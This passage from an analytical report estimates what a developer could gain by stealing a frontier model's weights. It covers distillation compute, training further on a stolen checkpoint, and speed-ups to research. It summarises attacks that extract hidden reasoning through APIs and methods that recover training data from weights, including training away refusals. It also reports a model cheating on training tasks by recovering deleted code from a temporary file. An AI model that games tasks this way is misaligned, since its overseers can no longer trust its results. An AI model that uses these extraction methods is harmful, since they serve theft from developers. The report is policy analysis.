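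The FLOP figures understate the chip time needed for writing, because the chips have to wait for memory and run at perhaps 5 to 20% of their peak speed, compared with 40% in training. Writing the 16 million exchanges would therefore take 0.01 to 0.05% of the training run's chip time, two to eight times the share in the table. Scoring existing text is like reading a prompt and doesn't have this problem, so the table assumes 40% for scoring too.

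Longer exchanges would take more compute. Lambert's estimate implies about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, up to five times the figure assumed here. Even at the upper end, generating all 16 million exchanges would take at most about 37,000 H100-days, or 37 days on a thousand chips.

The CNAS argument is therefore right about whose chips do the computing, but the amount of compute saved is small. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's busiest reported day would have occupied 350 to 1,400 H100s if Claude were the size of the example model. At 25,000 tokens, it would have occupied up to about 7,000, or 0.4% of the compute inside China. The financial saving would also be small, since 80 billion tokens cost about $2 million at $25 per million. With or without the weights, a distiller mainly avoids part of the research and training that made the teacher good.

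Using token probabilities on a large scale could also require a lot of storage. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, saving every probability at every position in 10 trillion tokens of text would fill about 3 exabytes, or 3 million one-terabyte drives. A developer could save only the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities at each position, which would take about 3 petabytes, or avoid storing them by running the teacher alongside the student during training.

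Training a competitive student takes far more compute than scoring the tokens. At six FLOP per active weight for each token, learning from the 10 trillion scored tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a student with 100 billion active weights, half as much again as the scoring, and 3 × 10²⁴ for one with 50 billion, slightly less than the scoring. But a student that is to compete with frontier models also needs the rest of its pre-training and a great deal of reinforcement learning, and the full run in the table takes 125 times as much compute as the scoring. CNAS itself says that chip controls limit the computing power available to absorb distilled outputs, and this arithmetic supports that claim much better than the claim about sparing Chinese chips.

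Token probabilities could save far more computing power than scoring uses if they shortened the student's training. For example, if a student reached the same quality with 10% less computing power, the developer would save 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twelve times what scoring uses. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has published such a measurement for a frontier-sized student. A developer could also avoid most of the computation needed to train a student by continuing to train the stolen model instead.

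### The gain as API defences improve

At present, weights would probably give a developer that already distills through APIs a moderate gain. The developer would get the teacher model's exact reasoning for every prompt, instead of only what its operators could extract, and could use the teacher to score its student models' attempts directly. It would no longer need thousands of fraudulent accounts or have to replace those the American company closed. The American company could also no longer see which skills the developer was trying to copy.

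That gain would grow if the companies closed off the hidden reasoning. OpenAI tested its new defences with automated attacks that tried to recover it. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current prompt, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the October flaw is a reason to expect that attackers will find routes the tests missed. Still, a method that works 0.2% of the time and risks losing an account on each attempt is of little use to a developer that needs millions of traces.

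Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to distil the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up and turned to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to get past. If other distillers do the same, API distillation will increasingly draw on models a generation old, while stolen weights would offer a current one.

Developers are also looking for ways to make reasoning traces harm a student model trained on them while keeping the teacher's answers good. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) argue that current versions of this technique have weaknesses. If the developer alters the text as the model writes it, a thief running the stolen weights could skip that step. Changes trained into the weights would be harder to undo.

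No defence can close the API route completely, because companies have to show customers the answers they pay for. Chen and colleagues improved all four of their student models using only Luna's short answers. The API route therefore limits how much weights can add for any model on general sale. That limit does not apply to models that an American company has not released, or to cyber functions that it reserves for a few testers. Chinese developers have no ordinary API access to those, so the weights could be the only way to use them as a teacher.

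## What could a developer learn from the weights, or build on them?

A developer that stole a frontier model's weights could read most of the model's structure from the file and recover some of its training text, but it would learn little about how to train a successor. It would probably gain more from training the stolen model further than from studying it. If the victim spent 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the model, repeating that training would take a Chinese developer about 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Companies that have built on open-weight models have made large gains with a small fraction of that compute, although the best-documented cases all started from models behind the frontier.

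### What the file shows directly

A weights file holds thousands of named arrays of numbers, and the size of each array shows part of the design. The table lists what an engineer could learn from the weights of a hypothetical model.

| In the file | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The same group of arrays, repeated 80 times | The model has 80 layers |
| An array with 200,000 rows and 8,000 columns at the start | The vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, and the model represents each one with 8,000 numbers |
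| An array in each layer that turns 8,000 numbers into 512 scores | Each layer has 512 experts to choose from |
| Arrays that squeeze 8,000 numbers into 500 before the model stores them | The model compresses its key-value cache, which saves memory in long conversations |
| One byte per weight, plus a scaling factor for every 32 weights | The developer stores the model in an 8-bit format |

Settings are harder to find than sizes. The scores show that each layer has 512 experts, but not how many of them the model uses for each token. An engineer could try several values and keep the one that gives the best text.

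These details would save a rival some experiments. For example, if a leading American model compressed its key-value cache, that would be evidence that the technique works at that scale. But Chinese developers already know many such designs. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 has a compressed cache, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The report describes how Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built its own model on K2.5.

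### Recovering the training text

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, and it could reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words.

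Training data is harder to extract through a chat service. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons: the chat format stops users from having the model continue a passage, and the model may refuse to recite its training data. Someone with the weights can leave out the chat format and train away the refusals.

Books and web pages recovered from the weights would be of little value to a Chinese developer, which can collect its own. The examples used in post-training would be more useful, because developers choose them to improve particular skills. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered some of these examples from OLMo 2, a model with public training data. Chat models use special markers to show where each turn begins, and they usually first see these markers in post-training. The team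 gave OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. It often wrote questions and answers very close to its post-training examples, including a multiple-choice arithmetic question that differed from the original only in its incorrect answer choices.

The team then used about 930,000 extracted examples to post-train the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 and compared the result with the same model trained on the original data. The scores below are percentages.

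| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The method also worked for reinforcement learning, which surprised the team because that kind of training rewards a model for good answers, not for repeating the questions. The team trained a small Qwen model on 57,000 mathematics problems and had it write 100,000 examples. They then filtered these to 57,000 and trained the original Qwen model on them, and it reached a similar level on four mathematics tests.

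A thief should expect less from a frontier model. Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 filtered out the bad examples, so the quality of the data did not come entirely from the small model. A mathematics problem also needs only a question and an answer, whereas a programming task for an agent needs a working copy of the software and a program that scores the result, and a model that reproduces the task description supplies neither. The recovered answers are the model's own output, so the method overlaps with distillation. Barbero and colleagues point out that anyone who distils a model may already be training partly on its original data.

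In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of a version trained further on hidden data. The difference shows the direction in which the hidden data moved the weights. They then searched public text for documents that would move the base model's weights in the same direction, using the further-trained model to label them.

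At sorting news stories into four topics, a model trained on the selected documents scored 80%, compared with 66% for one trained on random documents and 88% for one trained on the hidden data. The corresponding scores on film reviews were 64%, 55% and 81%. The selected documents are therefore only a partial substitute for the hidden data. The method also needs an earlier version of the model, which a thief who copied only the finished weights would lack. The largest model in the experiments had 3 billion weights.

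### What the weights leave out

The weights do not include the training data or code. They also do not show which data the developer filtered out or how it intervened during training, as the investment firm Sequoia Capital notes in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The weights contain no record of the experiments that failed.

Cursor's work on Composer 2 shows how specific this missing knowledge can be. When its engineers used a fast approximation of division in a 4-bit number format, reinforcement learning broke down after about a hundred steps, though the same approximation caused no trouble in an 8-bit format. They also found that one common way of scaling 4-bit numbers leaked information from later tokens into earlier ones. Nobody could discover either problem by inspecting the finished weights. Chinese engineers can read about both because Cursor published them, but the leading closed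 developers rarely publish such details.

Banerjee similarly argues that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", and so would teach an attacker little about AI research. He makes an exception for a model that has learned its developer's secrets. If OpenAI had trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could try to extract their contents by questioning the model. The same could apply to a model that keeps learning while in use.

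A reader replied below his post that developers probably don't include their methods in the training data, and that a thief might not be able to extract them by prompting anyway. The memorisation studies partly support both the post and the reply. Barbero and colleagues found that models reproduce a training example more readily if the training data also contained similar ones. A thief might therefore recover a technique that appears in hundreds of internal documents and code files, but probably not one that appears in a single memo. The thief would also have to test any training recipe the model produced, since it could be convincing but false.

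### Algorithmic insights

Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect those secrets. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including better model designs, ways of preparing data, post-training methods and tricks for running a model cheaply. According to the report, weights can reveal some of these insights, but most exist elsewhere.

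Algorithmic insights are harder to confine than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and a file of several terabytes takes time to copy. Insights are spread across many computers and people, because many employees need them for their daily work. Some of the most valuable, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, are short enough to explain over the phone. The 20 specialists RAND consulted considered human routes, including recruited insiders and careless conversation, highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. This is expert judgement rather than a count of real thefts, but it suggests that guarding the weights well would not protect the insights.

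Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The method is useful only to a developer with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and a large Chinese AI company has all three.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If an American developer's methods were eight months ahead, a Chinese company that stole all of them could reach the same performance with half the compute. That would cut a 145-day training run by about 72 days. Over two such runs, the company would save as much compute as it would by stealing the finished model, and each later run would add to the savings.

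This comparison rests on assumptions that favor insights. The eight-month figure is an average for the field, mostly from a period when developers published many of their best ideas, and no public measurement shows how far Chinese methods trail American ones. In some areas they may not trail at all. RAND's report cites DeepSeek as a developer whose efficient methods partly made up for weaker hardware. The report does not estimate what any particular theft would be worth.

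### The training run a thief avoids

A developer with a stolen checkpoint does not have to repeat the training that produced it. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 145 days and, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, cost about $700 million.

The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is an assumed total for the whole training run, including post-training. Pre-training could be a small part of that. The example model uses 200 billion weights per token, so pre-training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of the total.

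| Training avoided | FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Time on 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, as assumed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 2 years |
| Pre-training only, on 40 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 14 days | 69 days |

A thief who took the finished weights would avoid the whole training run. If the thief got only a checkpoint from before post-training, they would avoid just the training done up to that point and would still have to turn the model into a useful assistant.

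Stealing a model's weights would save a developer the cost of the final training run and of the research and test runs before it, although the developer would not learn the results of that earlier work. DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million of computing it reported for its V3 model left out these earlier costs. The saving is smaller the closer the thief's own model is to the stolen one, because a company whose model is almost as good has already paid for most of what it would be stealing.

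### Developers who built on another company's weights

There is no public case of anyone further training a stolen frontier model, but companies often further train open-weight models. According to Sequoia Capital, Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026.

Cursor's Composer 2 is probably the closest parallel to a stolen checkpoint, because Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, a large model that could already work as a programming agent. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token. Cursor continued K2.5's pre-training on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in conditions that copied Cursor's own product as closely as possible. The table gives scores in per cent from Cursor's report, with the original developer's published score in brackets where it differs.

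| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2's largest gain over K2.5 is on CursorBench, but Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and trained the model for the same kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than K2.5 did when Cursor measured it, but less than one point higher than K2.5 did when Moonshot measured it. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was 14.4 points over Cursor's measurement and 10.9 over Moonshot's. Cursor therefore made a real improvement, but a smaller and narrower one than its CursorBench result alone would indicate.

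It also took a lot of computing power. Only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training, a Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor made Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's own training took 85% of the total compute for that model, which scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, as The Decoder reports in *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Moonshot's work thus saved Cursor only 15 to 25% of the compute in the finished models.

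A smaller project got good results with far fewer chips. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American company Prime Intellect post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The work took two months on 512 Nvidia H200s, including test runs. The resulting model, INTELLECT-3, scored 69.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The team reports this as 8% better than Z.ai's own post-trained version, which is the fairest comparison because both started from the same base model. Much of the training data consisted of reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 model, so DeepSeek deserves part of the credit.

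In these cases, outsiders improved a model without its developer's training code or data, and in INTELLECT-3's case did better than the original developer on at least one test. This does not show that an outsider could push a frontier model further ahead. Composer 2 started well behind the best models of its time in programming and roughly caught up with them, whereas a thief would start near the frontier, where there are fewer known ways to improve.

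Still, a better starting point seems to help later training. Cursor continued pre-training a small Qwen model for three different lengths of time, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before the reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. If this holds for larger models, a developer would get more from post-training by starting with a stolen frontier model than with its own weaker one.

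### The cost of further training

We can use these projects to estimate how much computing similar work would take on the 5-trillion-weight example model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the forerunner of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens (Digital Applied, 2026), which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP, Cursor used at least three times that amount for Composer 2 and almost six times for Composer 2.5. Below, we convert these amounts to chip time at 40% of peak speed, then assume the example model would process the same number of tokens.

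| | INTELLECT-3 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 12 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Further training, in H100-days | 31,000 | At least 260,000 | At least 490,000 |
| Same work on the example model, in H100-days | 520,000 | At least 1.6 million | At least 3.1 million |
| Days on 100,000 H100-equivalents | 5 | At least 16 | At least 31 |
| Share of the assumed full run | 4% | At least 11% | At least 21% |

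Reinforcement learning usually runs well below 40% of peak speed, so the figures for Cursor's models probably understate the chip time. Frontier developers may also need longer and harder tasks to make further progress. Even so, a company with 20,000 H100-equivalents could match the INTELLECT-3 programme on the example model in about 26 days, compared with two years for the full run.

Reinforcement learning also suits China's scattered chips better than pre-training does. Of the 60 servers that Prime Intellect used for it, 44 only generated attempts and 16 trained the model. The servers that generate attempts don't have to be near the others. Cursor spread its own across sites in the United States and Europe and sent each site only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes per update for a trillion-weight model. A Chinese developer could therefore generate attempts on H20s in several cities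 and keep its best chips together for training.

### Obstacles to further training

A thief who copied the weights from a server that runs the model would not get the optimiser state, which is the data the training algorithm uses to calculate how much to change each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, which would fill 40 terabytes for the example model at four bytes per number. Lacking them is inconvenient but not serious. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their optimiser state either, so people who build on these models start with new averages and gradually increase the size of the changes. Prime Intellect did this over the first 300 training steps.

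The thief might not know which optimiser the victim used. Senghaas and colleagues cite evidence that a model pre-trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, does best if developers also use Muon in post-training. But a different optimiser can still work. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, and Cursor made large gains on K2.5 with a version of Adam before switching to Muon for Composer 2.5.

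Hardware could be a bigger problem. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia B300s, and its training code uses number formats built into Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can't lawfully import. Prime Intellect's use of H200s suggests that a thief could train on older Nvidia chips with other formats, but training would be slower. Training on Huawei's Ascend chips would be riskier, since DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on them.

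Mixing the two makers' chips could also disrupt training. Small differences in arithmetic can cause a mixture-of-experts model to use different experts when it generates an attempt than when it trains on that attempt, so the training corrects the wrong parts of the model. Cursor dealt with this by recording which experts the model used during generation and making the training chips use nearly all the same ones. A developer that generated attempts on Ascend chips and trained on Nvidia chips would probably see larger differences.

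The thief would also need suitable training tasks. Chinese developers have their own reinforcement-learning environments, and Prime Intellect has published all of those it used, including software tasks that draw on more than 20,000 ready-made copies of programming projects. But developers choose tasks that their own models solve only some of the time. A much better stolen model would solve most of them every time, and a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. Cursor had this problem as its own model improved, so it created harder tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The model found ways to cheat, in one case by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover temporary file. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools, and a thief would need similar checks for a model whose abilities it does not know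 well.

Cursor had another advantage over a thief. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, through a company that hosts the model for reinforcement learning. A thief could not openly hire such a company or ask the model's developer how it works.

A stolen checkpoint also fixes most of the model's design. Engineers can add small parts, such as the extra layers that Cursor trained to guess several tokens ahead, but a much larger model normally needs its own pre-training. After building two models on K2.5, Cursor began training a significantly larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor had gained access to the Colossus 2 data centre, so the change does not prove that K2.5 had reached its limit. To do the same, a thief would have to pay for a full training run and plan it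 with its own methods.

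## Would a stolen model speed up Chinese AI research?

A stolen model could speed up AI research at a Chinese company, but 2026 models would probably make that research less than twice as fast. Running 30,000 automated researchers on the example model would take only about 3,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents, but their experiments would need far more chips, which the company wouldn't get by stealing weights. Future models may do much more of the research themselves, and forecasters disagree about how much a shortage of chips for experiments would then slow the company's research.

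### The case for stealing a research model

Banerjee gives a hypothetical example of why an unreleased model could be worth stealing for AI research. In it, OpenAI uses a future GPT-8 internally and its research goes five times as fast. A thief running the same model would also speed up its research fivefold, which could let a lagging country overtake the leader. The gains would outlast the stolen model because they would go into the thief's own later models.

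The fivefold speed-up would require compute as well as the stolen weights. Researchers choose a question, write code, run an experiment on chips, study the result and start again. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasting models that represent this process with three inputs: the share of research tasks that AI can do, the compute for running the AI, and the compute for experiments. A theft would increase only the share of tasks. It would also leave fewer chips for experiments, because the thief would have to run the stolen model on some of them.

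Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why this matters. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a company's project takes 10 days of people's work and 10 days of waiting for experiments, so p is 0.5. A model that does the people's work ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. The table compares this company with one that has the same researchers and runs the same experiments but has one-seventh of the chips, roughly the ratio of China's chips to those of the United States.

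| | Many chips | One-seventh as many |
|---|---|---|
| People's work | 10 days | 10 days |
| Waiting for experiments | 10 days | 70 days |
| Whole project without the model | 20 days | 80 days |
| Whole project with the model | 11 days | 71 days |
| Speed-up | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |

On these numbers, a stolen model would hardly help the thief, even if it were very useful to its owner. The example understates the benefit, though, because a company with few chips would design smaller experiments.

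### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a theft in detail. In the scenario, the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent lead American and Chinese AI, respectively. The authors express AI's contribution to research as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. All the figures for 2027 are the authors' assumptions.

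In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and is about six months behind. Its leaders consider stealing OpenBrain's Agent-1, which could have made Chinese research nearly 50% faster earlier that year, but they wait for a better model because they expect to get perhaps one chance. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and decides not to release it. China steals Agent-2 in February by copying about 3 terabytes in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours.

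DeepCent at first struggles to run the model efficiently on a mixture of weaker chips. In a footnote to AI 2027, the authors assume that Agent-2 itself helps to fix the software, so that within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans. By August the two companies compare as follows:

| August 2027 in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute | 20% | About 10% |
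| Progress multiplier | 25 | 10 |
| Pace of progress | | Half of OpenBrain's |
| Position | In the lead | Two months behind |

AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its lack of compute. OpenBrain has also moved on to Agent-3, while DeepCent still uses its own further-trained version of Agent-2. The stolen weights don't account for all of DeepCent's speed, because a spy also passes it OpenBrain's methods until August.

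The theft therefore keeps China competitive by cutting its lag from six months to two, but the gap in research grows because each month now contains much more progress. With a multiplier of 1.5 to 2, the original six-month lag was worth 9 to 12 months of progress without AI. With OpenBrain's multiplier at 10 in June and 25 in August, the two-month lag is worth 20 to 50 months.

A real thief would probably have fewer chips than DeepCent, the fictional Chinese developer in "AI 2027". The scenario places the equivalent of 2 million H100s at a single Chinese site by February 2027 and 5 million by August. Epoch AI expects the real site at Ulanqab to have the equivalent of 388,000 in late 2027, about one-thirteenth of the scenario's August figure.

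### What the authors and a commenter have revised

The authors now expect the main events to happen later. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records a first, moderate change in May 2025. In July they added a year and a half to their median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a leading company's best engineer at any coding task. In November they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates had been somewhat later even at publication. They replaced the whole forecasting model in December 2025.

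These changes affect the scenario's dates more than its reasoning about the theft. Someone who commented on the scenario before its release has challenged a different assumption, that China steals a leading model only once. In the scenario, OpenBrain responds to the theft by closing many of its data centres' fast internet connections. Copying Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, would then take more than three months, which implies a limit of roughly 1.3 megabytes per second.

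The commenter now thinks China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. Developers have been moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves may be able to compress what they take more than the authors assumed. At the same speed, a file one-tenth the size would take about nine days to transfer. A second theft would be especially valuable for research, because OpenBrain keeps replacing its best research model.

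*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the scenario's supplements, reports strong agreement in polls at AI security workshops that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. The polls make one theft seem plausible, but they are little evidence of whether a thief could repeat it against a company that had improved its security.

### What automated researchers would cost

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. If each wrote 50 tokens per second, they would write 1.5 million tokens per second in total. We estimated earlier that the example model would produce 125 to 500 tokens per second per chip, so running this many agents would take 3,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the compute inside China. Long prompts could double the number of chips needed. But agents also spend time waiting for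 tests and experiments to finish, so their average may be lower than 50 tokens per second.

The cost rises with the number of weights the model uses for each token:

| Model | Weights used per token | H100-equivalents for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Example model | 200 billion | 3,000 to 12,000 |
| Three times larger | 600 billion | 9,000 to 36,000 |
| As large as AI 2027's Agent-3 | 10 trillion | 150,000 to 600,000 |

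Automated researchers therefore need little compute only if the model stays near its assumed size. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) has OpenBrain run 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-weight model in early 2027, each generating 230 tokens per second, on only 400,000 H100-equivalents. He calculates this from memory speed and assumes special inference chips. The arithmetic would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, 3.5 times the combined peak of 400,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if 4-bit arithmetic quadrupled that peak, the chips would have to run at 86% of it. His agents would probably need more chips than he allows, and a thief without the special inference chips would need even more.

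Experiments also need chips, and Dean expects their share of compute to grow fastest. The table applies his percentages to the amount of compute he attributes to a leading American company.

| | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Running automated researchers | 160,000 (4%) | 420,000 (6%) | 900,000 (6%) |
| Research experiments | 240,000 (6%) | 980,000 (14%) | 5.3 million (35%) |

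He caps the researchers' share at 6% because a company with more researchers would lack the chips to test their ideas. He calls these percentages a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

The evidence is better on how much compute a real company uses for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half for research and development, including training, and the other half to serve customers. The research and development share, roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents, is equal to almost half of the compute inside China and at least 70 times what the 30,000 agents would need.

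The gap has probably grown since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that imply OpenAI's compute will grow about fourfold in 2026, to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese company with 100,000 could spare 12,000 to run a stolen model's agents, but would have only 88,000 left for experiments, training and its customers.

### How much does AI speed up research now?

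AI systems have improved quickly at parts of the research process. The CORE-Bench test measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the limit of what the test can measure fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful, but it is easier than deciding which experiment is worth running next.

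According to an index Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26% were also a share of working time and took no time at all, Amdahl's law implies that research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast, though Claude also helps with much of the rest.

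Anthropic found in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but it did not believe that the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This was despite Claude writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that people now have to review so much more code that review has become the slowest step. A Chinese company that stole Claude would also need people to review the code it wrote.

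A Chinese company that stole the model would gain less from it than Anthropic does, because Chinese companies already have capable programming agents. Suppose a company's own agents make its research 1.3 times as fast as it would be without them, and the stolen model would make it 1.8 times as fast. The theft would then speed up the company's research by a little under 40%. Both figures are invented, since no Chinese developer has published a comparable measurement, but the gain should be measured against the company's existing agents whatever the true values are.

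Anthropic's estimate describes one company at one time, so it is of little use for predicting what happens if each model helps to build a better one. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a July note from a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, introduces a paper that its two authors wrote with seven other economists. The paper works through simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. The two authors complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, and they treat whether an acceleration is coming as an open question. The differences in meaning matter for theft because a stolen model could make a thief's engineers more productive without starting a process of ever-faster improvement.

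### Can better experiments make up for fewer chips?

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how much research slows down when chips are scarce. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research, which uses more compute, and to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. If researchers worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, they would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work. They would then progress 30 × 0.22, or about seven, times as fast as before.

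This is much more favourable to a thief than the earlier example with fixed experiments, where the thief gained almost nothing. If the 40% rule also holds between companies, and at other scales, a company with one-seventh of the chips works at about 46% of its rival's pace. A model that made researchers ten times as fast would make both companies progress four times as fast (10 × 0.4), so the thief would still work at about 46% of the owner's pace.

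The difference comes from how well researchers can adapt to having fewer chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland list several ways in which superhuman coders could get more from the same hardware:

| Change | Guessed effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Moving chips quickly to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Finding bugs first and stopping failed experiments early | 1.2 to 2 times |
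| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Shared blind spots, because the coders are copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

Together these give a speed-up of 5.8, which the authors round down to 5. Extending the same method to an AI that does all of a researcher's work gave 417, which they considered too high, so they settled on 25 based on their surveys. A method that can be wrong by a factor of 17 is also weak evidence for the estimate of 5. A Chinese company might also gain less than an American one, because scarce chips have already pushed developers such as DeepSeek to waste less computing power.

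Choosing better experiments could matter more. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, all friends of theirs, to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher with one where everyone was average. The median answer was that the first company's research would go 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better selection of experiments. By the 40% rule, having one-seventh of the chips would slow research by a factor of only about 2.2, so a model with excellent judgement could more than make up for the shortage.

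However, the thief would need a model with that judgement about which experiments to run, and even the fictional Agent-2 lacks it. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but it chooses them only as well as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. The model's owner would also benefit from any improvement in judgement, so the theft would remove one of the owner's advantages but not its advantage in chips.

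AI 2027 seems to assume that chips become a tighter limit as AI improves. With half of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent would progress at about 76% of OpenBrain's pace under the 40% rule, but the scenario puts it at half. DeepCent's weaker model explains some of the difference, but half is also the pace one would expect if progress depended only on experiments.

Critics doubt the size of the speed-ups for a related reason. In the discussion of a post titled *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one commenter explained that a "superhuman AI researcher" must be able to do everything researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research abilities. A system that meets this definition leaves no slow human step in the research, but it still has to wait for experiments.

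Training the next model also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that it requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each round needed the full training run assumed earlier, that run would take about 17 days on the 850,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had for research and development in 2025, and about 145 days on 100,000. A thief could shorten its rounds by training the stolen model further instead of training a new one from scratch.

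## How long would the advantage last?

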